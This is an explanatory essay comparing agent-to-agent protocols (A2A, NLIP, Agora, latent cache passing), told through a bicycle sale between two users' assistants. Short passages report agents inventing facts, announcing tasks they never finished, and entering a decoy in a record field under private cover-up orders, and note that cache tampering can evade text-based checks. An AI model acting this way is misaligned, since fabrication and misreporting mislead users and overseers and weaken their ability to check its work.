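The states don't describe the substance of the deal. "Input required" applies to both a counter-offer of $130 and a question about Ana's height. "Completed" could mean that the two sides have agreed on a price, or that Ana has the bicycle. If Ben's assistant marks the task completed on agreement and Ana's assistant takes this to mean that Ben has handed over the bicycle, they have misunderstood each other despite using the protocol correctly. A completed task also accepts no further messages, so if the rusty chain comes up afterwards, the assistants have to open a new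 task, which they can link to the old one through a shared conversation number.

A2A suits an agent that delegates a job, such as writing a report, to another agent. Two people haggling over a price don't quite fit that pattern, because each wants something from the other. The difference matters most for the records, because the server creates the task and decides which messages to keep in its history. In the bicycle sale, Ben's assistant is the server, so it controls the official record, and Ben gains if someone later remembers the price as $130. According to the specification, clients should not rely on messages for critical information, and results belong in an "artifact", a separate output attached to the task. Ana's assistant should therefore ask for the final terms as an artifact and keep its own copy of everything.

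In 2024 an earlier project, the Open Voice Interoperability Initiative, was working on a way for assistants from different makers to join the same conversation. Its envelope was also a small structured message around the words, but it treated people and programs alike as participants and allowed more than two in a conversation. That would suit the six friends planning their weekend better than a chain of clients and servers.

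NLIP keeps no task states. The conversation token connects the messages, and everything else about the progress of the sale has to be in the text. Ben's assistant would write that it is checking with Ben, or that the offer stands until Friday. Text can describe any situation, including ones A2A's designers didn't think of, but each assistant has to work out from the conversation whether an offer is still open.

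### Text, data and the trouble with "lock"

Both protocols let the sender choose how much structure to use. Each part of an A2A message contains exactly one of four things: text, a file, a link to a file, or structured data. Ana's opening offer could go into a data part:

```
{"data": {"price": 105, "currency": "USD", "lock": true}}
```

Ben's card lists plain text as the only format his assistant accepts, so his assistant could refuse this message with a standard error. Ana's assistant would then have to put the offer into a sentence. If the card also listed structured data, Ben's assistant could read 105 as a number with no risk of mistaking it for a frame size.

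But A2A does not define "price" or "lock". It guarantees only that the data has a valid form. "Lock: true" might mean that Ana wants the lock included, that she knows Ben has one, or that she already owns one and doesn't need his. "$105 with the lock" is clearer because English has conventions for "with" that this made-up label lacks. Labelled values are more precise than words only when both sides have agreed on what the labels mean.

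A2A allows such agreements through extensions. A marketplace for second-hand goods could publish an extension that defines the fields of an offer, and agents could list it on their cards or make it compulsory. NLIP likewise has a "generic" format for private arrangements between parties. Two of the nine protocols that Sander and colleagues classified let agents agree on a schema during the conversation. All of these methods require the same kind of work that KQML's users faced when they wrote an ontology, but only for trades where someone thinks it is worth the trouble.

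Advertising seems to be one of them. Companies are building agents that buy and sell advertising space, so the agents on the two sides have opposed interests, as Ana's and Ben's do. Rijo reports that the reference agents of IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for the industry, mainly use MCP's structured calls and use A2A for conversational queries.

The main difference in NLIP is that natural language is the default. Structured data is one of its six formats, but the committee's slides describe it as a secondary way to interact. Every conforming assistant must accept English text, so Ana's and Ben's assistants are certain to have one format in common even if they share no schema. A2A doesn't guarantee a common format, because an agent's card may list only formats that Ana's assistant can't produce.

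### Eighteen protocols and the question of meaning

The pattern in A2A and NLIP holds more widely. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, surveyed 18 protocols for communication by AI agents, including A2A and MCP but not NLIP. They borrowed their framework from human conversation. Two people need a channel through which they can hear each other, a shared grammar, and some way to make sure that they mean the same thing. The survey accordingly has three layers:

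- The **communication layer** covers transport, streaming (sending a reply piece by piece) and security.
- The **syntactic layer** covers schemas, the life cycle of a task and error handling.
- The **semantic layer** covers clarification, shared context and verification, meaning checks that a plan or result matches what the sender intended.

The researchers read each protocol's official specifications and stated design goals, and judged whether it supports each of these nine features explicitly, partly or hardly at all. They did not run any of the software. They call the result an interpretive comparison, not a ranking.

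Transport gets the top mark in 13 of the 18 protocols, but clarification gets it in only three: A2A and two research designs, Agora and PXP. Most of the protocols can deliver a message and confirm that its form is valid, but have no rule for what the receiver should do when the meaning is unclear. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask whether the customer means Springfield, Illinois or Springfield, Massachusetts. Most of the 18 protocols would deliver the request correctly, but nothing in them would prompt the receiving assistant to ask.

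It's debatable how much this matters for assistants built on language models, because they can ask "Which Springfield?" in plain English whether or not the protocol has a mechanism for clarification. A protocol's low mark for clarification therefore doesn't show that agents using it fail to clarify. Yuan and colleagues reply that developers then have to build the missing checks into their own instructions and software. Each does it differently, and the hidden differences make agents harder to connect.

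A2A's top mark presumably reflects its "input required" state, which gives an agent a standard way to pause and ask, but this helps only if the agent notices that it needs to ask. If Ben's assistant is sure that "Saturday" means this Saturday and Ana's is sure it means next Saturday, neither will pause. A protocol could address this by requiring a read-back before any task counts as completed, even if no one has doubts, but A2A does not.

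The read-back that Verma and colleagues recommend also appears in the NLIP committee's slides, where it catches a mistake. An agent tells a directory that its operations are idempotent, meaning that repeating a request does no more than making it once. The directory's language model records the opposite, and the agent corrects the error during the read-back. But the core standard does not list a read-back among the exchanges that every NLIP assistant must support.

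The same slides contain a less reassuring example, apparently by accident. The directory asks another agent whether its operations are idempotent, and the agent replies that it can't interpret the message. The directory records a "no" and reads it back, and the agent confirms it despite not having understood the question. Ana's assistant could make the same mistake if it confirmed "quick-release skewers included" without knowing what they are.

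### Who uses these protocols

In April 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, up from about 50 at its launch, and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their cloud platforms (*A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026). The foundation also reported active use in several industries.

Figures for actual use are much lower. Rijo reported in November 2026 that 5 of 22 AI firms were using A2A. Dougherty, a developer who recommends the protocol, wrote in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (September 2026) that its usage remained low even though many programming kits supported it. He said the most advanced groups of agents still ran on a single machine, where a protocol for connecting unfamiliar agents has little to offer. These figures don't really contradict the Linux Foundation's, because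 a company can support a standard by adding it to a product, and its customers may never switch it on.

NLIP is newer, and there seems to be no comparable count of its users. Ecma offers free reference software. In its slides, the committee groups A2A with "single vendor protocols" and expects the industry to converge on an open standard such as NLIP. The "single vendor" label was already out of date in 2026, since Google had given up control of A2A the year before. The committee also suggests a more modest role for NLIP, linking groups of agents that use different protocols internally. That seems more plausible, because a plain sentence is easier to pass between two incompatible systems than a task number.

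Hardly any of this concerns personal assistants. Among the Agent Cards in the APIs.io directory, those with the most skills belong to businesses that sell services to other software, such as company records or payment processing. The only hint of consumer use is in Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), which places A2A in production on "mobile platforms at OS scale". This could mean that a phone's operating system uses A2A between its own assistant and apps, but it is not evidence that one person's assistant uses it to reach another's.

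Accounts of how Instinct and Muse reach people mention phone numbers, email and messaging apps, not A2A or NLIP. Nobody seems to have described a shared protocol between assistants from different companies. Today, Ana's assistant would most likely contact Ben's by email or text message.

An email also has an envelope, which carries the addresses of the sender and the recipient, the date, an identifier, and usually the identifier of the message it answers, which keeps a conversation together. Attachments have labels for their format. The receiving mail service can often verify that a message came from the domain it names. Email therefore covers transport, addressing and content format, and provides a rough form of identity, as NLIP does over the web. It has no task states, no list of skills and no standard place for a machine-readable price.

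Ana would hardly miss those things in the sale of a single bicycle. They matter far more to a company whose agents handle ten thousand orders a day and can't run a language model over every message to find out which orders are still open. Email also suits a private sale better because Ben already has an email address, whereas A2A works only if his side runs a server that supports it.

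## What words cost, and the faster alternatives

Ana's first question to Ben's assistant is about eighty characters long. Sending it takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing. It takes longer and costs more for her assistant's model to write the question and for Ben's to read and answer it. Some studies of assistants' communication costs measure only the delivery and others mainly the models' work, so their results can look contradictory.

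### The price of a sentence

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. Reading is cheaper than writing because a model can process all the tokens in a text at once but has to produce its own text one token at a time. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration*, paid $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. At those prices, writing and reading Ana's question, which is roughly 18 tokens long, would cost about a thirtieth of a cent in total.

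The text around the question costs more than the question itself, because with each message a model also has to process its instructions, its notes on the user and the conversation so far. If these come to 3,000 tokens, processing them costs 0.9 cents for each assistant, nearly thirty times the cost of Ana's sentence. Shortening the sentence would therefore save almost nothing compared with handling the message without a model, which avoids nearly the whole cost.

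Long conversations make this worse. Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants exchange 20 messages of 50 tokens each. The messages total 1,000 tokens, but if each model rereads the whole conversation before writing a message, the two models together read 9,500. In *LDP*, Prakash (2026) tested a protocol in which the receiving side keeps the history so the sender doesn't have to resend it. Over ten rounds, this removed a 39 percent token overhead.

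Dobrovolskyi measured the time and cost of a system in which a coordinating agent received questions about open-source software and passed parts of them over A2A to four specialist agents. A simple question took about 20 seconds and cost 1.6 cents, while a comparison of several projects took 45 seconds and cost 7.9 cents. All the agents ran on one computer, so the network added hardly any time. A single agent with the same sources answered simple questions in 9 seconds, but its comparisons cost 13 cents because everything it looked up stayed in the text it had to process. These figures include the research as well as the messages, and they come from one model and one application. A few cents is cheap when buying a $120 bicycle, but it adds up for a shop that answers thousands of enquiries a day.

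### What the races between protocols measure

*The Cost of a Hop* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared message delivery under NLIP and A2A on three Apple computers. In the test system, one agent passes on a transcribed question, a second uses a language model to choose suitable Reddit forums, and a third searches those forums. The handover to the search agent involves no language model, so measuring it isolates the protocol's own overhead.

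| Step measured | Computer | NLIP | Standard A2A software | A2A time ÷ NLIP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light handover | M2 Pro | 7.9 ms | 66.1 ms | 8.4 |
| Light handover | M1 | 7.2 ms | 68.8 ms | 9.6 |
| Light handover | M3 Pro | 7.6 ms | 31.5 ms | 4.2 |
| With the language model's work | M2 Pro | 778 ms | 859 ms | 1.1 |

NLIP was up to nine times faster than A2A in these tests. Nearly all of the gap came from opening the connection, which on the M1 took the A2A software 63 milliseconds and NLIP under 3. Sinha and colleagues think the A2A software fetches the other agent's card and sets up a new client for every request, though they have not confirmed this in its code. The tests don't show that ordinary language is faster than structure, because both protocols carried text and composing a message took less than a fifth of a millisecond under either.

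Two further results support that explanation. A different program for the same A2A protocol took about half as long as the standard one on the first two computers. When the researchers let the standard software reuse its connections, it was about as fast as NLIP on the newest computer and slightly faster on one of the two steps, taking 9.0 milliseconds compared with NLIP's 10.5. On the M1, it still took almost three times as long as NLIP.

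Sinha and colleagues say their findings challenge the assumption that structured protocols are inherently faster than natural language, but the experiment can't support a conclusion either way because no run replaced a sentence with a set of fields. It compares the software for two envelopes, one request at a time, and uses a pre-1.0 version of the A2A software. Two of the researchers also co-wrote a paper presenting NLIP. The result is still useful to anyone building a system whose agents make hundreds of small handovers, though Ana would save perhaps half a second over the whole sale.

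*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference. It compares A2A with IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the research design Agora. In one test, a coordinator distributed 1,000 search questions among four worker agents. The model and instructions stayed the same, and only the protocol changed. The job took 40.3 minutes with ACP and 55.0 with Agora, or 36.5 percent longer. A2A was nearly as fast as ACP.

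An average request took between 9.7 and 13.1 seconds, but converting a message into the protocol's format took at most 4 milliseconds with four workers, so conversion can't explain the gap. Du and colleagues credit the faster protocols' simple, reusable connections and the small amount of negotiation before each request. The ranking also changed with the task. A2A did best at answering questions about documents, while ANP and Agora had the strongest security features. The 36.5 percent difference is a reason to test a protocol on the job it is meant for, but it is weak evidence about whether the agents should write sentences.

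### Sentences against fields

Prakash gave small language models the same kinds of tasks either as ordinary text or as a "semantic frame", a short structured message with separate fields for the type of task, the instruction and the expected output. The text version used 1,215 tokens on average, while the frame used 765, or 37 percent fewer. The frame also cut the time from 24 seconds to 14. A third version, in A2A's structured format, used 1,128 tokens, only slightly fewer than plain text.

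Prakash observed no loss of quality with the frames. However, each version had only 20 tasks, and the scores, assigned by another language model, varied so widely that the study could have missed a moderate loss. The saving in tokens is better supported, at least for these small models.

Structured formats don't always use fewer tokens, though. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) reports the opposite for a related task, choosing which of a model's own tools to use. Across 14 models, choosing in plain language took 25.2 percent fewer tokens than choosing in a structured format. Two of the smaller models never produced a correct structured answer, mostly because they couldn't write valid JSON, the data format that A2A and NLIP use. GPT-5 did about equally well both ways.

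JSON uses many tokens for quotation marks, brackets and repeated field names. More compact notations exist, but they are less common in models' training data. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), one called TOON uses up to 18 percent fewer tokens but lowers accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The loss grows over several turns, because the model has to try again whenever software can't parse its message.

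Forcing a model to keep to a format can also make its answers worse. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes asking for JSON from enforcing it with software that blocks any token that would break the format. Asking made little difference and sometimes helped. Enforcing it lowered one model's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points and another's by 25.3. An assistant's maker can avoid much of this loss by letting the model reason in free text before it fills in the fields, but must then pay for the free text as well.

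When a model still handles every message, how much fields save over sentences depends on the model and the notation. They save more when both sides agree on the fields and ordinary software does the rest.

### Agora: start in words, then write down a format

Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, built Agora around that saving. They describe three qualities that are hard to combine, which they call the agent communication trilemma:

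- **Versatility:** agents can exchange many kinds of messages.
- **Efficiency:** running the agents and carrying their messages costs little.
- **Portability:** makers can support the protocol with little programming.

A banking interface with a fixed set of fields is efficient and fairly easy to support, but it handles only banking. Systems built on ontologies can cover almost any subject, but programmers have to write software for each one, as KQML's users did. Ordinary language is also versatile, and every language model already handles it, but someone has to pay to run the model each time.

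Agora's agents use several methods instead of one format with all three qualities, and they choose between them according to how common an exchange is. For very common exchanges, they use existing standards and software that people wrote. For rare ones, they use ordinary language. For those in between, they negotiate a format of their own.

Marro and colleagues demonstrate this with two agents. Alice manages bookings for guided tours of London, and Bob supplies weather forecasts. At first Alice asks for the forecast in a sentence, and Bob's model looks it up and writes a sentence back. After several exchanges, the two use ordinary language to agree on a format. Alice will send a place and a date, and Bob will return the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for the weather. Each model then writes a small program for its own side. After that, the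 programs exchange the data without running either model.

The agents save the agreement as a "protocol document", a plain-text description of the fields and what they mean. Its name is a hash, a short code that software calculates from the text, so two agents that use the same name should have the same document. Every message gives this hash and an address where the receiver can find the document. If the hash is empty, the message is in ordinary language. (The 2024 specification uses SHA-1, a method for which researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017. Strangers with money at stake would need a newer one.)

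If a program fails unexpectedly or the other side can't use the format, the models can go back to writing to each other in ordinary language. They can also pass the document on to agents that took no part in the negotiation. One side may use a program while the other uses a model. For example, a bicycle shop with 500 enquiries a month could use a program, while Ana's model reads the document once and fills in the fields for her single enquiry.

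To test the idea on a larger scale, Marro and colleagues connected 100 agents running on three language models. 85 of the agents acted for users, and 15 provided services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery. Running the models for 1,000 requests cost $36.23 when the agents used only ordinary language and $7.67, about a fifth as much, when they used Agora.

Ordinary language still accounted for 54 percent of that smaller bill. Checking whether an existing format would work took another 22 percent, writing the programs 17 percent, and negotiating 6 percent. Each negotiation was more expensive than any other activity, but negotiations were rare because agents could reuse each other's formats.

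The test suited Agora in several ways. A few agents sent a large share of the requests, which made it more worthwhile to write programs to handle them. Each request needed only one question and one answer. The agents didn't haggle, and none had a reason to put a self-serving definition into a format. But Ana and Ben's assistants would have to agree on what "price" includes when each had a stake in the answer.

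Later designs use the same idea. In the *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025), agents describe their needs in language, agree on a format, generate the code for it and test the code together before using it. They can save the result for other agents, but the designers haven't worked out how to reward sharing. Prakash's protocol has a simpler safeguard. Agents start with the richest format both support and, if it fails, fall back step by step to plain text. But Agora's slow result in ProtocolBench shows that a protocol designed to make fewer model calls can still take longer to get through a queue.

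### When a format pays for itself

Whether two assistants should bother depends on how often they will repeat the exchange. Let *F* be the one-time cost of agreeing on a format and writing the programs. Let *c*L be the cost of one exchange in language and *c*R the cost of one in the format. After *n* exchanges, language has cost *n* × *c*L and the format has cost *F* + *n* × *c*R. The two totals are equal when

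*n* = *F* / (*c*L − *c*R).

Suppose agreeing on a format costs $0.50, each exchange in ordinary language costs $0.02, and each exchange in the format costs $0.001. The break-even number of exchanges, *n*, is 0.50 / 0.019, or about 26.3, so the format is cheaper overall from the 27th exchange. At that point, the total is $0.527 with the format and $0.54 with ordinary language.

In Marro and colleagues' weather example, agreeing on a format and writing the programs cost $0.043, while an exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020 on average. If the programs cost almost nothing to run, the format is cheaper overall from the third exchange. Weather queries need only a very simple format, though, and more complex ones may take longer to break even.

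Cheaper models may barely change the break-even point. If *F* consists entirely of model calls, halving model prices halves both *F* and *c*L. The break-even point rises a great deal if a person has to check the agreement. If $50 of an engineer's time replaces the 50 cents, the format saves money only from the 2,632nd exchange. Two friends' assistants arranging a weekly game of tennis would take about fifty years to reach that number, but a marketplace could reach it easily.

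If one formatted exchange in ten fails and the assistants have to repeat it in language, the break-even point in the first example moves from the 27th exchange to the 30th. Misreadings in language make the format pay off sooner. If one exchange in a thousand in language leads to a $20 mistake that the format would have prevented, that adds an average of two cents to every exchange in language. This doubles the cost of language and moves the break-even point to the 13th exchange.

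None of this helps with the bicycle. Ana and Ben will trade perhaps a dozen messages and never deal with each other again, so their assistants should use ordinary language or an existing format.

### Gibberlink

In February 2025, a video showed two AI voice agents on the phone, one calling for a customer planning a wedding and the other answering for a hotel. Once each knew the other was an AI, they switched from English to rapid electronic chirps. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko had built the demonstration, called Gibberlink, at a hackathon in London.

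Gibberlink's chirps carried ordinary text, though many viewers took them for a private machine language. Gibberlink used GGWave, an existing program that turns characters into sounds, much as a modem does. A person listening could not follow the conversation by ear, but anyone could have read it by running the same program on a phone held next to the speaker.

Gibberlink's sounds were not much faster than speech. GGWave, which produces them, carries roughly 8 to 16 characters a second, and a person speaking at 150 words a minute gets through about 15. The assistants did save the work of generating a voice and running speech recognition, and they were less likely to mishear a name. Their language models still had to read and write every message. Two assistants with an internet connection can send the text directly, so Gibberlink is mainly useful when a phone call is the only link.

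### Passing numbers instead of words

Some researchers try to let models communicate without words. When a language model reads a text, it calculates a large set of numbers for every token and stores them in a key-value cache, which it uses while writing. Ordinarily, the sender's model turns the result of its calculations into words, and the receiver's model calculates a new cache from those words. If the sender passes on its cache directly, it can skip the writing and the receiver can skip the reading.

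*Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports a method that delivers the receiver's first token up to 12.2 times faster than text does. It works between models of different sizes without extra training, provided their caches have exactly the same shape. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) instead train an adapter that translates a summary of one model's cache for another. In their early experiments, this was 8.5 times faster than text and more accurate. A version of their adapter takes up 13 megabytes, compared with 956 for an earlier one.

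Most of these methods need close cooperation. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 works, and most of the methods assume that both agents run the same model. Even when two models' caches have the same shape, the same numbers may represent different things in each. Both sides also have to allow access to their models' internals, which companies with closed models generally do not offer to outsiders. If Ana's and Ben's assistants come from rival companies, neither company has much reason to give the other that access.

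Distance is another obstacle. Liu points out that setting up the transfer and sending, adapting and inserting the cache must take less time than the method saves on reading and writing. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, stores about 147 kilobytes per token, so the cache for a 1,000-token text is about 147 megabytes, while the text itself is about 4 kilobytes. Over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, the uncompressed cache takes 12 seconds to arrive. These methods make most sense inside a data centre, where the transfer can be very fast.

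A faster channel is of little use if the content doesn't arrive. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* They gave the sender a few made-up facts that the receiver could not otherwise know, then asked the receiver a multiple-choice question about them. They passed on either the right cache or one from a different example. In a system called LatentMAS, where both agents used Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered every question correctly with the right cache. With a cache that lacked the needed facts, it got about a quarter right, as expected from guessing among four answers.

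On standard tests that the receiver could solve alone, however, a cache from the wrong question worked about as well as the right one. In the Qwen models, any advantage of the right cache was smaller than the 2.8-point gain over text reported for LatentMAS. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a better score alone does not show that one model has passed a useful thought to another.

They also tested C2C, which connects two different models, so it is closer to Ana and Ben's situation. The receiver got about 23 percent of the questions right whether or not it had the correct cache. When the researchers put the same facts into the receiver's instructions as text, it got nearly all of them right, which showed that the questions were answerable. They tried only one released version of C2C, and other adapters may do better. But this is their most relevant result for two assistants that have different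 models and private facts to exchange, and it doesn't support replacing words with caches.

### Is human language the wrong medium?

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that words lose information, a more fundamental problem than their slowness. A model's internal state consists of thousands of continuous numbers, while a sentence is a string of tokens from a fixed list. Many different states can produce the same sentence, so the receiver can't recover the sender's state from the sentence. It forms a slightly different state and replies from that. Over many turns, they think, these errors accumulate until the agents' states diverge.

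According to Liu, choosing one token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits of information, while a single internal state has room for more than 40,000. But the assistants may not need that much room. The terms of the bicycle sale take only 20 bits: 10 for a price in whole dollars below $1,000, 2 for a yes or no on the lock and another on the lights, 3 for the day of the week and 5 for the hour. A single sentence can easily convey them.

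Ana's and Ben's assistants also don't need to share the same internal state. Ana's assistant has read that she would pay $150, and sending the cache it calculated from that text could reveal her limit to Ben's side. The message "Would he take $105?" leaves her limit out. Zhou and colleagues treat this kind of omission as a loss, which is reasonable for a team of agents with one owner. When the assistants' users want different prices, the omission is a large part of why a message is safer to send than a cache.

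The argument doesn't give enough evidence for its claim about drift. Its formula adds up the errors from every turn, as if nothing corrected them. People correct each other all the time in conversation, and an assistant can ask which Saturday the other means or read back the price. Errors might still accumulate, depending on how often and how well the assistants check.

Zhou and colleagues cite other researchers' reports of agents that repeat themselves, lose track of a task or announce that they have finished something they never did. These problems are real, but it is less clear that language causes them. An agent that wrongly writes "I have booked the table" could just as easily set a field called "booked" to "true". To show that language is the cause, researchers would have to give the same agents the same task with different kinds of messages, and also use models that can exchange internal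 states reliably.

The argument is stronger for agents that run the same model in the same data centre and cooperate on a long calculation. Turning every intermediate result into prose may well be wasteful there, and no user is waiting to read it. Liu makes a similar division, in which closely connected agents exchange internal states but use language across organisations or wherever people need to review what happened.

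### What people lose when they cannot read the exchange

Even Zhou and colleagues accept that language makes agents easier to supervise. If Ana's assistant pays $140 for a bicycle without a lock, she can check the messages to see whether Ben's side refused a lower price or her own assistant never asked for one. She can also show Ben the message in which his assistant promised the lock. She could do neither with a record of cached numbers unless somebody built a reliable tool to translate it.

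When Cheng and colleagues gave a receiver running Qwen3-8B a swapped cache containing the facts from another example, about 64 percent of its answers followed those facts, compared with 21 to 23 percent in the control. There was no readable message in which a person could have spotted the error. Liu also reports that checks on the visible text can miss tampering with a cache sent alongside it. He suggests that agents exchanging internal states across organisations should attach a short readable commitment and bind it cryptographically to the internal state.

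A readable transcript records what the assistants sent each other, but it may not include their reasons, and users may not have time to read it. Still, it lets Ana investigate after something has gone wrong, and lets a company or regulator search thousands of conversations for the same fault.

This is an argument for messages that people can read, which need not be prose. Ana could understand a form that gives the price as 105 and the lock as included, perhaps more quickly than a polite paragraph. Ordinary software could also block any offer above $150 by checking one field. If the messages were free text, her assistant's maker would probably have to pay for a second language model to check each one before it goes out.

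## How assistants misunderstand each other

Ana's assistant and Ben's can exchange clear messages and still disagree afterwards about what they agreed to. Each records the deal according to its own reading of the conversation, and using ordinary language does not guarantee that the two records match.

### Ambiguous words and unstated assumptions

Suppose Ben's assistant proposes "Saturday at six" for the collection. Six could be morning or evening, and it's unclear which Saturday is meant. Linguists call it ambiguous reference when the same words can refer to different things. Private data makes the problem worse, because each assistant chooses the sensible reading given what it knows. Ben works all day, so his assistant means 6 p.m. Ana's assistant can't see Ben's calendar, but it can see that she has a dinner that evening and goes running at dawn, so it writes down 6 a.m.

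An unstated assumption is harder to spot because there is no ambiguous word to ask about. Suppose the photo in the advertisement shows the bicycle with its lights on, and the assistants settle on "$120 with the lock". Ana's assistant takes this to mean everything in the photo plus a lock. Ben's assistant had removed the lights from the offer several messages earlier, when it lowered the price to $130. It takes the same words to mean the bicycle and a lock, without the lights.

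To notice either problem, an assistant has to keep track of what the other side knows and believes, which psychologists call theory of mind. Models have become much better at this. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports scores on a strict test, in which a model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers every question about it correctly. The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60, while people scored 87.5. But the test supplies the questions, whereas Ana's assistant has to think of asking which six Ben's assistant means.

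### Invented facts

Ana wants to know how old the bicycle's chain is, and Ben's notes don't mention it. His assistant might answer that he replaced it last year, because that is the kind of thing sellers of used bicycles write. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), an analysis of 900 records of agents at work, found four recurring patterns, one of which was that models replaced something missing with a plausible alternative. Agents also invented details in Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which they traded goods on behalf of the company's employees.

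Ben's assistant may invent a fact without intending to deceive anyone. If it invents the claim that the chain is a year old, both assistants record the same false information. Comparing their records would not reveal the error, as it could with "Saturday at six".

### Losing track over many messages

Language models have trouble when facts arrive one or two at a time, as they do in a sale. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions from existing tests into single facts. One instruction was an arithmetic problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. A simulated user then revealed at most one fact per message. The six kinds of task included writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. The experiment covered 15 models, with ten runs of everything, and produced more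 than 200,000 conversations.

On average, the models did 39 percent worse when the instruction was split across several messages than when they received it all at once. They kept about 95 percent of their original performance when the same fragments came together in one list, so the rewording did not explain the drop. Their best runs became only 16 percent worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep those assumptions when later messages contradicted them. In the bicycle sale, Ana's assistant might decide from the photo that the lights come with the bicycle, and still assume so after a later message withdraws them.

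Newer models have improved somewhat. Laban's team repeated the test on current models and found that performance dropped by 33 percent, and by only 10 to 20 percent for some models writing Python code, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The weakness also doesn't look permanent. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes extra training that recovered 75 to 100 percent of the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, and at least one kept nearly all its performance when the question came in pieces.

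Haggling adds another difficulty, because a counter-offer changes one term and the assistants have to remember that the others still stand. The nearest measurement comes from programming. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote a program and then adapted it to new requests over eight turns. Depending on the model, between 40 and 73 percent of the programs lost something that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. Terms of sale are much simpler than code, so Ana's assistant should do better, but it could well drop the lock from its record while negotiating the price.

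### Courtesy read as consent

Ben's assistant writes, "$115 sounds very reasonable, thank you! I'll mention it to Ben." Ana's assistant records a sale at $115, although Ben hasn't agreed to it. People make this mistake too, since "sounds good" can mean that someone accepts an offer or only that they have heard it. Assistants may make it more often, because developers train them to be agreeable and they put a friendly phrase into almost every reply. No one seems to have measured how often one assistant mistakes another's politeness for a commitment.

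Ana's assistant may also write "Perfect, see you Saturday" only as a pleasantry, and Ben may take it as a commitment and turn away another buyer.

### What a schema prevents and what it hides

A form with fixed fields helps with some of these errors much more than others.

| Error | What a form can prevent | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous reference | A full date, time and time zone have only one reading | The sender may have misread an earlier message before filling in the field |
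| Unstated assumption | A required yes or no on the lights makes both sides take a position | Anything without a field, such as a pump, stays unmentioned |
| Invented fact | Very little | "Chain replaced: 2025" looks the same whether it comes from Ben's notes or from a guess |
| Lost context | If every offer lists all the terms, nobody has to remember them | An old value can stay in its field after the terms have changed |
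| Courtesy read as consent | A separate "accept" message keeps agreement apart from thanks | An assistant can send "accept" before Ben has approved |

Software can check that a field contains a valid time, but that check won't catch 6 a.m. entered in place of 6 p.m. A form can even encourage an assistant to make up an answer. Ben's assistant could say in a sentence that it doesn't know how old the chain is, but if the form requires a date and has no option for "unknown", the assistant has to guess or abandon the form. If it guesses, the date appears without an "I think" to warn the reader.

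*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios in which each agent had private documents and worked for a different person or organisation. It found cases in which the agents' messages were correct but the records they filled in were not. A fact could pass from one agent to the other in a message and never reach the matching field in either side's record. One agent named the right computer in its message but entered a decoy in the field that counted. This may have been deliberate, since some agents in the security scenarios had private orders to cover something up, but a check on the record's format would have missed it either way.

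### Grounding

People misunderstand each other constantly, but it usually does little harm because they check as they go. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls this process grounding. One person says something, the other gives evidence of having understood it, and they continue until both believe they understand each other well enough for their purpose. A nod may be enough for a remark about the weather, while someone taking down a telephone number usually repeats it.

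Assistants can judge whether they have understood each other only from their messages. "OK" is weak evidence, since an assistant can write it even when it has misunderstood. Repeating "Saturday at six" is little better, because it is as ambiguous as the original. A useful read-back states the terms more exactly: "6 p.m. on Saturday, December 12, at Ben's address; $120; lock included; lights not included." Ben's assistant then has to compare each item with Ben's calendar and instructions. If it only compares the read-back with its own last message, it will confirm any mistake in that message.

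Laban and Hayashi tested something similar by having the simulated user restate every fact in a single message at the end of a conversation, after which the model tried once more. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, about halfway back to the 93.0 it achieved with the full instruction. Restating all the earlier facts at every turn helped less, raising the score to 65.3. The restatements were complete because the simulated user had the whole list of facts, so the model's own earlier answers, which were still in the conversation, presumably held it back. This suggests that an assistant's maker could have the model write the final record from the confirmed terms alone, without showing it the haggling that led to them.

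### Ten facts at 98 percent each

Some simple arithmetic shows why even reliable assistants need a read-back. Suppose the sale depends on ten facts, such as the price, the lock, the lights, the day, the hour and the address, and each has a 0.98 probability of arriving correctly. The probability that all ten arrive correctly is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Nearly one sale in five would therefore have something wrong with it. Now add a read-back that catches and corrects 80 percent of the errors. The probability of an error in any one fact falls from 0.02 to 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and the probability that all ten are correct becomes

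0.996¹⁰ ≈ 0.96.

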